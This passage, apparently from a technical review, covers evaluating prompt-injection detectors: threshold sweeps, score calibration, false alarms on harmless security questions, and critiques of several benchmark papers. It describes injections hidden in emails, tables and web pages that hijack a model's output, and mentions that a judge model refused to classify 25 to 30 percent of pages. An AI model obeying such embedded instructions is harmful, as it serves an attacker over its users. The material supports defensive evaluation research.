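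Partial AUROC suits a team that knows the highest FPR it could accept but hasn't settled on an exact rate. Precision-recall area mainly interests the people who review flags, and only when the test set has a realistic base rate. On a balanced test set, a detector can look precise even if nearly all its flags would be false alarms in real traffic.

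## Telling a misplaced threshold from a weak detector

A detector can miss attacks because its threshold is too high, or because it gives many attacks the same scores as harmless text. At a single threshold, these two faults can look identical. Suppose a team wants a recall of at least 80% and an FPR of at most 1%, and tests two invented detectors:

| Threshold | X: recall | X: FPR | Y: recall | Y: FPR |
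|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.1% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.4% | 49% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.8% | 58% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.5% | 80% | 15.0% |

X and Y have the same results at a threshold of 0.5. X meets both targets at 0.2, so its only problem was a misplaced threshold. Y is too weak for this team because it has to flag 15% of benign inputs to reach 80% recall.

### The diagnosis in order

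1. Sweep the threshold through every score that occurs in the labelled test data, and record recall and FPR at each one. Do this separately for each kind of benign traffic, including hard-benign inputs.
2. Look for a threshold that meets both targets. If there is one, check it on data that played no part in the search.
3. If there is none, read the benign inputs with the highest scores and the attacks with the lowest, and note how far they lie from the threshold on the log-odds scale.
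4. Choose a remedy that fits the errors:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| One threshold meets both targets | Move the threshold |
| Each source has a usable threshold, but they differ | Use one threshold per source, if the product knows the source |
| The threshold works, but people read the scores as probabilities | Recalibrate the scores |
| No threshold works, and most errors involve one kind of text | Retrain on verified examples of that text |
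| No threshold works, and the errors are of all kinds | Use another detector |

The sweep should use the classifier's actual scores as thresholds because an evenly spaced grid can skip the useful ones. For example, a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 has no threshold that separates a score of 0.9985 from one of 0.9999, although their log-odds are 6.5 and 9.2.

### Harmless security questions that score like attacks

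Shire and Kim did most of this diagnosis on detectors they trained themselves. The main collection in their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, has 35,000 prompts: 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. About half are injections, mostly from public datasets. The benign prompts, which GPT-4o-mini paraphrased, come mainly from four public collections of instructions and chats.

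A separate set of 1,472 hard-benign prompts contains no attacks. The researchers selected 872 from real conversations and instructions in three public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly, keeping prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and prompt design. They wrote the other 600, in eight groups that include attack analysis, guardrail design and role-play fiction. In an audit of 200 hard-benign prompts, one researcher confirmed 197 as benign, and a second annotator, who couldn't see the first one's labels, agreed on 199 of the 200. Labelling errors are therefore too rare to explain the results below.

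They trained three kinds of detector five times each: a logistic regression on word frequencies (TF-IDF) and two fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The table gives averages over the five runs, at a threshold of 0.5 except in the last two rows:

| | TF-IDF | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the main test set | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| F1 on the main test set | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
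| FPR, ordinary benign prompts | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| FPR, hard-benign from public collections | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| FPR, hard-benign written by the researchers | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Thresholds that maximise F1 | 0.518 | 0.112 to 0.664 | 0.010 to 0.904 |
| Lowest FPR on public hard-benign prompts with F1 of at least 0.95 | 24.1% | 27.7% | 22.6% |

DeBERTa's near-perfect AUROC compares attacks with ordinary benign prompts, so it doesn't show how attacks rank against hard-benign ones.

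#### Why the thresholds vary while the results don't

The five DeBERTa runs had F1-maximising thresholds of 0.010, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, but their F1 scores were almost the same, with a standard deviation below 0.001. In one run, 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts scored at most 0.1 and 32.1% scored at least 0.9, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would lower the hard-benign FPR only from about 37% to 32%. If scores on the main test prompts are similarly concentrated near 0 and 1, the F1-maximising threshold would depend on only a handful of prompts, which would explain why it varied so much between runs.

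The wrongly flagged prompts score well above the threshold, in the same range as the attacks. One cause may be that people who ask about attacks use the same words as attackers. A list of hand-written patterns, which the researchers included as a crude reference, caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of hard-benign prompts. The TF-IDF detector gave high weights to words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden", and it gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help with a system prompt that resists role hijacking.

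False positives also vary with sentence structure. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public hard-benign prompts that contain explicit instructions, such as "act as a", and 24.7% of the others. It also flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS but only 4.7% of those from Dolly. The training data may contribute to this gap, since Dolly supplied some of the benign training prompts and LMSYS supplied none. GPT-4o-mini had also reworded all the benign training text but apparently not most of the attacks. The detectors may therefore have partly learned to flag unpolished human writing, but the low rate on Dolly's prompts suggests that this isn't the main cause.

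#### Whether any threshold meets both targets

Shire and Kim looked for a threshold with an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test set and an FPR of at most 10% on hard-benign prompts. They found none for any detector in any of the five runs. The closest run, which used DistilBERT, had an FPR of 12.3% on the public prompts.

The conclusion depends on requiring an F1 of 0.95, which takes a recall of about 90% when there are few false alarms on ordinary prompts. When the researchers chose thresholds on the hard-benign test set, DistilBERT could meet both a 10% and a 5% limit on false positives there, with a recall of 78.9%. This is a best case, because they used the test labels to choose the thresholds. For a team that needs a recall of only 75%, DistilBERT's main problem might be its threshold.

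The figures for DeBERTa contradict each other. The paper gives the minimum hard-benign FPR of 15.5% mentioned earlier, but it also reports that DeBERTa can meet the 10% limit with a recall of up to 92.2%. That recall would mean an F1 of about 0.955, which would meet both targets, yet the sweep found no threshold that did. The sweep used steps of 0.002, so it had no thresholds between 0.998 and 1. A finer search might find a usable one there, since Jacob and colleagues found one for the original PromptGuard at 0.99988. The evidence that DeBERTa has a serious problem with hard-benign prompts is strong, but the claim that no threshold meets both targets is less certain.

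#### Detectors trained elsewhere

The researchers also tested two public detectors, each at 0.5 and at the threshold that maximises its F1 on PIDS-Bench's validation data. The last column covers benign prompts that they had wrapped in JSON, padded with other text or given a prefix resembling a system prompt:

| Detector | Threshold | F1 | Recall | FPR, all hard-benign | FPR, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
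| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5 | 0.904 | 85.8% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.002 | 0.929 | 91.3% | 32.2% | 66.5% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.5 | 0.804 | 94.4% | 80.4% | 100% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.986 | 0.813 | 88.7% | 69.4% | 100% |

Tuning raised F1 in both cases but didn't remove the false alarms. ProtectAI's tuned threshold is the lowest nonzero value on the grid, so F1 may peak at a lower threshold. DeBERTa-PI flagged every reformatted prompt at both thresholds, which suggests a weak detector rather than a misplaced threshold.

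At a threshold of 0.5, ProtectAI flagged 8.3% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections, compared with 41.0% of those the researchers wrote. So it can keep its FPR on the public prompts below 10% with a recall of 85.8%, although its F1 at that threshold is below 0.95.

#### What retraining repaired

Shire and Kim then added 419 hard-benign examples of the kind they had written themselves to the training data, and retrained both language models:

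| FPR at 0.5 | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.4% | 1.2% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% |

Retraining almost eliminated false alarms on prompts like the new examples, but made little difference on real users' prompts. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 gave similar results on the public prompts. When the researchers ran the old models at the new models' tuned thresholds, the overall hard-benign FPR stayed near its old level, so the improvement came from the training data, not the thresholds. F1 didn't fall on the main test set, but on medical, legal, financial and programming text it fell from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT.

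For teams that write their own hard-benign examples, a test set from the same writers would make the repair look complete when it is only partial. Nobody has yet tested whether training on prompts from the public collections would fix the rest.

#### Low precision is a different problem

DeBERTa's precision falls from 89% to 7% when attacks drop from 10% to 0.1% of inputs. Its recall and FPR stay the same, so the detector has not become worse. Its figures imply an FPR of about 1.3% on ordinary prompts, which is far too high when attacks are so rare. The first thing to try is a stricter threshold.

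Hard-benign traffic would lower precision further. If one benign input in ten resembled the public hard-benign prompts, DeBERTa's precision with attacks at 0.1% of traffic would be about 2%. A stricter threshold would then help much less, because many of those prompts score above 0.9.

### What score calibration can change

Expected calibration error measures how far scores are from behaving as probabilities. It divides the N inputs into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of attacks:

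ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

Suppose 900 inputs have an average score of 0.05 and 3% of them are attacks, while another 100 have an average score of 0.95 and 80% are attacks. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.033. Many papers use a variant that compares the detector's confidence in its chosen label, attack or benign, with how often that label is correct.

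Three common methods learn a correction from labelled data that the detector wasn't trained on. Let z be the log-odds of the original score:

- Temperature scaling replaces z with z / T and has one parameter, T.
- Platt scaling replaces z with a × z + b. It is a logistic regression with the detector's output as its only input.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It starts with the share of attacks at each score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower share. It can fit more shapes than the other two but needs more data, and inputs in a merged group all get the same new score.

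As the example of Prompt Guard 2 showed, temperature scaling can't change any decision at 0.5. Platt scaling can. With a positive a, the new score exceeds 0.5 when

a × z + b > 0, or z > −b / a

If a is 0.5 and b is −2, an input with z = 3 (a score of 0.95) gets new log-odds of −0.5 and passes. Moving the threshold on the original scores to z = 4 (a score of 0.982) would produce the same decisions. Isotonic regression is also equivalent to moving the threshold, in this case to the point where the fitted share of attacks first exceeds one half.

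Detectors A and B from the earlier example show why the offset b matters. B's log-odds are always 1 higher than A's, so B has a higher FPR at a threshold of 0.5, and temperature scaling can't change that. Platt scaling on balanced data would ideally give 3z + 1.5 for A and 3z − 1.5 for B. For any given input, the two detectors would then produce the same probability, and at 0.5 both would have an FPR of 6.7% and a recall of 93.3%.

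#### A claim about monotonic recalibration

Shire and Kim fitted temperatures of about 2.0 for DeBERTa and 1.8 for DistilBERT. This roughly halved both calibration errors, from about 0.011 to 0.005, but the hard-benign FPR stayed at 38.3% and 47.0%. They recognise that temperature scaling cannot change the FPR at a threshold of 0.5. But they also claim that no monotonic recalibration (one that preserves the order of the scores) can move the wrongly blocked inputs below 0.5, because their scores are too high.

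That claim is wrong. Take five invented inputs and subtract 3.5 from each one's log-odds:

| Input | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Harmless security question | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Attack | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Attack | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary request | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The harmless question now passes at a threshold of 0.5, but so do the two attacks that scored below it. Any order-preserving map that lets the question through also lets through every attack with a lower score. The same would happen with the original scores and a threshold of 0.97.

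Later in the paper, Shire and Kim correctly state that monotonic recalibration doesn't change which combinations of recall and FPR a detector can achieve. Their main conclusion therefore has to rest on the threshold sweep. The temperature experiment doesn't support it, because the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 would have stayed the same for any detector.

#### What earlier work on guard models found

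Researchers began studying the calibration of guard models, which judge whether content is harmful, before most of the work on prompt-injection detectors. In the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for classifying prompts, at 14.4%. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a guard model can classify well and still give misleading probabilities.

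The paper also tests contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. This method measures the model's log-odds on a content-free input, such as a single space, and subtracts that value from the log-odds of every other input. Subtracting a constant has the same effect as moving the threshold. WildGuard rates a space 99.5% safe, so after the correction it flags any input it originally gave more than a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. Its average error on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Llama Guard 2's average error fell from 22.9% to 20.0%, but its error on OpenAI's moderation dataset rose from 13.7% to 39.4%. Anyone who uses contextual calibration should therefore recheck the FPR, even if they only wanted better probabilities.

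Temperature scaling was safer but helped little. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and used it on all the other datasets. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. For MD-Judge, a model that checks responses, the error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

With suitable data, the same method can reduce calibration error much more. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items cut the error on the other half to between a third and a sixth of its original value. The decisions did not change, so Llama-3.1-8B, for example, still flagged 85% of benign content.

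Hu concludes that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses. That is true at a threshold of 0.5, but an offset or a new threshold would also change the balance. Llama's 85% could come from weak ranking, a misplaced threshold or both, and only a threshold sweep would show which.

### Missed attacks with scores near zero

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas examines how sure a detector is when it misses an attack. The study covers three classifiers (ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2) and a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. The classifiers' thresholds, set for a 1% FPR on benign prompts from the deepset collection, were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021.

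Biswas kept these thresholds fixed and changed the data. Two of the tests place instructions in emails and tables from BIPIA. One uses 60 scams and pieces of misinformation. The other uses 150 "hijacks", which make the model do something unrequested but not obviously harmful, such as answer in emoji or translate its reply. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the FPR:

| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Qwen judge |
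|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompts | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% | 31.2% / 1.0% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% | 46.7% / 0.1% |
| Hijacks in documents | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% | 80.5% / 0.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% | 8.1% / 8.8% |

The classifiers' miss rates range from 1% to 97%, partly because their false-positive rates also vary with the benign text. The documents were probably easier to read than real ones, because the median test input was only 19 tokens long.

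Biswas tested the injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence. Of those that ProtectAI or the larger Prompt Guard had missed, 38% to 44% succeeded. The injections that the detectors caught succeeded at a similar rate, so the detectors were not selectively stopping the dangerous ones.

#### Which detectors a new threshold could help

For the hijacks, Biswas reset each classifier's threshold to allow a 1% FPR on the documents themselves. ProtectAI then missed 99.3% of the attacks, the larger Prompt Guard missed 96.0%, and the smaller one missed all of them. Their AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.63, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing, so these detectors are too weak for this task and need retraining or replacement.

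In a further experiment, ProtectAI's average score for the same harmless-looking instructions was 0.60 when they were surrounded by 600 characters of neutral padding, but only 0.007 when they were surrounded by an ordinary document of the same length. Length therefore can't explain the low scores. A detector meant for tool outputs would need training examples in which ordinary documents contain such instructions.

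The Qwen judge, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.909 on the hijacks. Its fixed threshold produced an FPR of only 0.1% on the documents, so there was room to lower it. But the AUROC isn't enough to show that this was purely a calibration failure, as Biswas calls it. If attack and benign scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.909 would give a recall of about 33% at a 1% FPR, compared with the 19.5% the judge caught at 0.1%. A lower threshold would probably help, but the judge might still miss most hijacks. Measuring its recall at a 1% FPR on these documents would show whether it does.

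#### How much the severity measure adds

Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the attack's score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every combination of classifier and test with at least ten misses. Biswas interprets this to mean that the detectors are nearly certain that the attacks they miss are benign.

When thresholds are this low, severity has to be close to 1, because a missed attack scores below the threshold t and its severity is therefore above 1 − t. For the larger Prompt Guard, t is 0.004, so even an attack that scores just below the threshold has a severity of about 0.996. The paper acknowledges this limit and adds that the missed attacks score below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty.

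In documents, the larger Prompt Guard's missed attacks had an average score of about 0.002, half its threshold, which is a difference of only 0.7 in log-odds. ProtectAI's missed attacks among the deepset prompts averaged about 0.001, compared with a threshold of 0.028, a difference of about 3.3. The severities, 0.998 and 0.999, are nearly identical and hide this contrast. Reporting how missed attacks rank among benign inputs would be more informative. If most of them score higher than 95% of benign inputs, a somewhat lower threshold could catch most of them at an FPR of about 5%.

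Severity matters more when a product uses fixed score bands, for example by sending every prompt that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to a reviewer. The reviewer would never see these missed attacks. Biswas concludes that human review of uncertain cases would help little, but this depends on the band, and one just below each detector's own threshold could still include many of the misses.

#### Why a small calibration error can hide missed attacks

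On the scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.06 over all inputs and 0.91 over the attacks alone. Biswas attributes the difference to dilution. If a detector misses m attacks with scores near zero, they add at most m / N to the overall error, where N is the total number of inputs. Fifty such misses add at most 0.05 among 1,000 inputs and 0.0005 among 100,000. Severity doesn't change with N because it averages only over the missed attacks.

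The arithmetic is right, and a small calibration error is not evidence of high recall. But the error of 0.91 doesn't show that the scores are badly calibrated either, because for attacks alone the measure is just the average distance of the scores from 1. The test had 60 attacks among 838 inputs, or 7.2%. A detector that gave every input a score of 0.072 would be useless but perfectly calibrated on this data, and its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93.

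Prompt Guard's overall error of 0.06 is not a good result here either, since a detector that scored every input zero would have an error of 0.072. Comparing it with this baseline would have exposed the problem without a new measure.

When attacks are rare enough, a low score can be a correct probability even if the detector misses many attacks. A team that uses the scores as probabilities therefore needs to measure both calibration and recall.

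### When calibrated scores justify a shared threshold

After calibration, a shared threshold can have the same meaning for every detector: flag an input if its probability of being an attack exceeds some value. That value can come from the costs of the two kinds of error. The detectors may then have different false-positive rates, but each makes the best use of its own scores for those costs. This is a fair comparison if four conditions hold:

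- Each detector's calibration method includes an offset, as Platt scaling does. Temperature scaling alone would leave A and B with different false-positive rates.
- All detectors use the same labelled data for calibration, kept apart from both training and test data.
- This data has the same kinds of inputs as the traffic, and the scores are corrected for the traffic's base rate.
- There is enough data near the threshold to check the probabilities there.

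A change in the base rate is the easiest problem to fix. If A and B are calibrated on balanced data but attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, subtracting 6.9 from every log-odds corrects for the difference. At a threshold of 0.5, both detectors then have a recall of 21% and an FPR of 0.007%. Without the correction, their FPR stays at 6.7%, and fewer than 2% of their flags are attacks.

A change in the kind of text is harder to correct. The larger Prompt Guard's FPR at its fixed threshold rose from 1.0% on deepset to 14.5% on documents, so a calibration map fitted on deepset would also fail on documents. If a product receives both kinds of text, a single map can be right on average but wrong for each kind. Hard-benign inputs cause the same problem. After temperature scaling, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa had a calibration error of 0.005 on their standard data, but it still gave about two in five hard-benign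 prompts a probability above 0.5.

Calibration data is also scarcest at the high scores where strict thresholds are set. A sample of 10,000 inputs with a 0.1% attack rate contains only about ten attacks, and a fitted probability above 0.9 would depend on a few of them. A mistake there would barely change the overall calibration error, because nearly all the inputs have low scores.

A shared threshold also has to suit the costs in question. Hu compares moderators at 0.5 under different costs and shares of harmful content, and finds that OLMo-2-7B is the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful. OLMo flags 9.8% of benign content and misses 54.1% of harmful content. With 5% harmful content and equal costs, its average cost per item is

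0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.12

A moderator that flagged nothing would have a cost of only 0.05. OLMo beats the other models mainly because a threshold of 0.5 is stricter for it, though still not strict enough. With an offset for the 5% rate, each model would flag far less, and a different model might be best.

If the team has a fixed limit on false alarms, each detector still needs its own threshold, even when scores are calibrated. Two well-calibrated detectors can have quite different false-positive rates at the same probability threshold, because one separates attacks from benign inputs better. It is then simpler to set each threshold from benign data.

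## Comparing detectors fairly and reporting the result

A fair comparison uses the same benign inputs and the same target FPR for every detector, with a separate threshold for each. Researchers make most of the decisions that could favour one detector before any scoring, so they should write those decisions down first.

### The matched comparison

1. Define an attack, choose the FPR that the product can accept, and decide what counts as one input.
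2. Collect benign inputs from the traffic that the detector will screen, and attacks from several families. Divide the benign inputs into threshold-setting data and test data.
3. Search each detector's published training data for the attacks and the benign inputs.
4. Run each detector as its developers document, and save every score, refusal and failed output.
5. Set a threshold for each detector from the same threshold-setting data and for the same target FPR.
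6. On the test data, record each detector's realized FPR for every benign source and its recall for every attack family.
7. Calculate intervals for the differences between detectors.
8. Report the results at each detector's default threshold in a separate column.

For the third step, Liu searched for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each clean text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. This search takes little work, but it misses paraphrases.

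Equal targets don't produce exactly equal false-positive rates on the test data. Suppose two detectors have a target of 1% and realized rates of 0.8% and 1.2%. In the two-normal example, raising the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points near 1% raises recall by about 1.4 points, so the second detector gains nearly 6 points of recall just from its looser threshold. If a table listed only the target, readers would attribute that gain to the detector itself.

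A report should give recall separately for each attack family because one family can dominate the total. In the test by Lan and colleagues, BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks but only 53 of the 5,630 benign inputs, while PIDS-Bench supplied 97% of the benign inputs. Their recall at 1% FPR therefore mostly measures how well a detector scores BIPIA's attacks above PIDS-Bench's benign inputs. They warn that the pooled results describe this mixture and are not a universal ranking.

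#### Intervals for a difference

Two detectors tested on the same attacks tend to catch many of the same ones. A paired interval takes this into account and is usually narrower than one that treats the two results as unrelated. Suppose detectors C and D each screen 500 attacks:

| | D catches | D misses |
|---|---|---|
| C catches | 260 | 40 |
| C misses | 15 | 185 |

C catches 300 attacks (60%) and D catches 275 (55%). Only the 55 attacks on which they disagree affect the difference. With b attacks caught only by C, c caught only by D and n in total,

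standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

That gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a 95% interval for C's lead of about 2 to 8 points. Treating the two results as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval of −1 to 11 points.

This calculation treats the thresholds as fixed, but they also depend on which benign inputs the researchers collected. A paired bootstrap can include that uncertainty. It resamples the threshold-setting inputs, benign test inputs and attacks with replacement, using the same samples for both detectors. It then recomputes both thresholds and records the difference in recall. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

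Accounting for uncertainty in the thresholds can change the conclusion. If the scores of C and D follow normal distributions with equal spread, a 1% threshold set on 2,000 benign inputs adds about 3.3 points of uncertainty to each detector's recall. If those two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.5 to nearly 5 points, and C's lead could easily be chance. The errors partly cancel if the same benign inputs score high on both detectors. The bootstrap in *Confidently Wrong* resamples only the attacks, so its intervals omit threshold error.

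The bootstrap has to resample whole groups of related inputs. *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages, matches each attacked page with a control page that is identical except that it lacks the injection, so a resample should include or leave out both pages together. The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are very few errors. If a detector has no false alarms on the test data, every resample has none either, and the interval for its FPR runs from zero to zero. The limit of about 3/n better reflects the uncertainty in that case. Shire and Kim give bootstrap intervals for F1 and FPR but omit them for AUROC, because the intervals are unreliable when AUROC is so close to 1. *Confidently Wrong* gives no severity figure when there are fewer than ten missed attacks.

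### Detectors that return only a verdict

A judge that answers yes or no has one operating point for each prompt. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,054 inputs, a mix of indirect injections and benign text, and ran a linear probe on the same inputs:

| Detector | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
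| Judge, prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, "security analyst" prompt | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe at 0.5 | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The prompts differ in more than strictness, since the second has higher recall and a lower FPR than the first. A paper that tested only the basic prompt would therefore make the model look worse than it is. Using the second prompt for a random 70% of inputs and the third for the rest would give an FPR of 1.4% and a recall of about 30%, almost three times the basic prompt's recall at the same FPR. The "security analyst" prompt also has an FPR of 91.1% on benign BIPIA emails, which is not apparent from its average FPR.

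To compare a judge with a detector that gives scores, researchers can read the detector's ROC curve at the judge's false positive rate (FPR). Suppose the judge flags 70 of the 2,000 benign inputs used to set thresholds, an FPR of 3.5%. If the researchers set the detector's threshold at its 71st-highest score on those inputs and flag only scores above it, the detector also flags 70, provided no scores tie. They then compare recall on the test data, and repeat the process for each judge prompt.

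In Fomin's table, the probe and the three-example prompt already have nearly the same FPR, and the probe catches 22 percentage points more of the injections. The table doesn't show whether the probe beats the "security analyst" prompt, which catches 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. The probe would catch at least 68.2% at that FPR, but the table omits the part of its curve that would show whether it reaches 93%.

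#### A lead that disappears at a matched rate

Fomin also read the probe's curve at the false-positive rates of other detectors, on the full collection. The comparison with Prompt Guard 2 shows why this matters:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, default threshold | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Probe at 0.5 | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |
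| Probe, threshold set for 0.4% FPR | 20.4% | 20.5% | 0.4% |

At the same FPR, Prompt Guard 2 catches about twice as many attacks as the probe, although the probe seems far better at both tasks at the default thresholds. Fomin's introduction nevertheless lists Prompt Guard 2 among the detectors that the probe beats on indirect attacks at the same FPR. The claim does hold for Llama Guard and for the judge with the basic prompt. At an FPR of 3.0%, the probe catches 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard catches 27.4%.

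#### Getting a curve from a judge

Anyone who runs Llama-3.1-8B as a judge can read its token probabilities. Liu computes a score from the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which gives a whole ROC curve and lets researchers set the judge's threshold like any other detector's. Fomin describes each judge prompt for the same model as a fixed operating point, but that is true only if researchers use the verdicts alone.

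Different prompts still produce different curves, so picking the best prompt on the test data unfairly favours the judge. Lan and colleagues avoided this by comparing three prompts on a separate set of 1,000 examples. If a provider hides the token probabilities, researchers can run several prompts and use the number of flags as the score. Four prompts give five possible scores, from 0 to 4, and cost four times as much to run as one.

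Two judges that return only verdicts are harder to compare. On the HTML version of the pages in *BrowseSafe++*, the published figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacked pages, with an FPR of 14.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80%, with an FPR of 4.0%. Astra has the higher F1, 91.6 compared with 86.5, but F1 depends on the share of pages that are attacks, which is half in this test. These results don't show which model would catch more attacks at the same FPR.

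#### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some judges refuse to classify a page at all. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 25% to 30% of the pages in *BrowseSafe++*, and the paper reports its results in two ways, with refusals counted as flags and with refusals left out. On HTML pages, the two sets of figures together imply that it refused about 42% of attacked pages and 18% of benign ones. From this we can also work out what happens if a refusal lets the page through:

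| Treatment of refusals | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 94% | 23.6% |
| Left out | 90% | 6.5% |
| Pass | 52% | 5.3% |

The first row applies to a product that blocks a page when the judge refuses, and the last row applies to one that lets the page through. The middle row applies only if a second detector handles the refused pages, and then that detector's errors count too. Reporting only the middle row would make the judge look better than it would perform in either of the two simpler set-ups.

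Fomin left out a fifth prompt, which asked the judge to reason step by step, because the judge never gave a readable verdict on adversarial inputs when using it. The prompt's recall would be 0% if these failures counted as passes and 100% if they counted as flags. A results table should therefore give the number of failures separately for benign inputs and attacks.

### Gate AI's protocol

The vendor of a detector called Gate has published one of the more elaborate attempts at a fair comparison. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, object to papers that tune a threshold for each dataset or don't disclose their thresholds. They test Gate on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks and use two kinds of threshold:

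- One global threshold applies to every benchmark. It maximises F1 while keeping the FPR over all benchmarks together at or below 1%.
- For comparisons with competitors, they reset Gate's threshold on each benchmark so that its FPR matches the one published for the competitor.

The global threshold solves a problem for products that can't tell the sources apart and so have to use one threshold for all of them. The results show how that threshold performs on each benchmark. The paper also reports results at a threshold of 0.5, where Gate's recall rises from 95.4% to 98.9% and its FPR rises from 1.0% to 4.2%.

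#### What the pooled cap hides

At the global threshold, Gate's FPR is 2.7% on NotInject, the collection of harmless prompts with attack-like words (about 9 false alarms in 339 prompts), and 1.4% on benign prompts from WildGuard (about 14 in 971). Going by the paper's figures, the 16 benchmarks have about 3,260 benign samples, so a 1% cap allows 32 false alarms. That leaves about 9 for the remaining 1,950 or so samples, a rate of roughly 0.5%. NotInject's rate is more than five times as high, even though the pooled result meets the cap.

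Gate would still have met the cap if all 32 of its false alarms had fallen on NotInject. The pooled FPR would still be 1%, but the FPR on NotInject would be 9.4%. Adding easy benign samples also lowers the pooled rate without any change to the detector. A cap on each source would prevent both problems, though it would lower recall somewhat.

The paper is inconsistent about which data it used to choose the global threshold. One passage describes searching over the same predictions used for the final results, and another describes using separate validation data. With over 3,000 benign samples, which of the two it used probably matters little for the pooled FPR.

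#### What the competitors' rates leave open

Matching a competitor's false-positive rate (FPR) is better than comparing F1 scores at unrelated thresholds, but Goehausen and Sousa take the competitor's FPR from other papers instead of rerunning its detector. Those papers may have used different benign samples, and a 1% FPR is easier to reach on an easy sample than on a hard one. F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test set, so F1 scores may not be comparable even when the FPRs are.

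For three benchmarks, the published results for Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, don't include an FPR. The paper sets Gate to a 1% FPR on these and marks the rows as exceptions. On one of them, Gate has an F1 of 99.5% and Lakera 69.3%. Part of this gap could come from the thresholds, because Lakera may have run at a much stricter one.

Resetting the threshold on the test samples can also improve the result without any change to the detector. On a BIPIA sample of 125 texts, Gate's F1 is 80.2% at the global threshold, below the best competitor's 88.0%. When the threshold is reset to give an FPR of 0.0% on that sample, Gate's F1 rises to 91.9%. A threshold set at the highest score among fewer than 125 benign texts has an expected FPR of at least 0.8% on new benign texts. The paper acknowledges that this kind of selection somewhat overstates F1.

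Its main table adds to the bias. For competitors other than Lakera, the table shows a matched comparison only if resetting the threshold improves Gate's score, so readers don't see the matches that lower it.

Some of the intervals are also too narrow. For ILION-Bench, the paper compares Gate's F1 of 0.845 on 400 samples with Lakera's 0.809 on 380. It draws subsets of 380 from the 400 and reports an interval of 0.837 to 0.854 for Gate. We would expect that width from leaving out 20 samples at random, so it is a poor measure of how much F1 would vary on new data. An ordinary bootstrap would give roughly 0.81 to 0.88, with Lakera's result near the lower end.

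Gate's largest advantage may be its training data. The headline results come from five-fold cross-validation by row, so Gate was trained on other samples from every benchmark it was tested on. Lakera and the other competitors may not have been trained on some of those benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa also run a leave-one-dataset-out test, which would be a fairer basis for the comparison, but they use it only as a diagnostic.

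### What a results table should include

Each item below prevents a specific misreading:

| Item to report | Error that it prevents |
|---|---|
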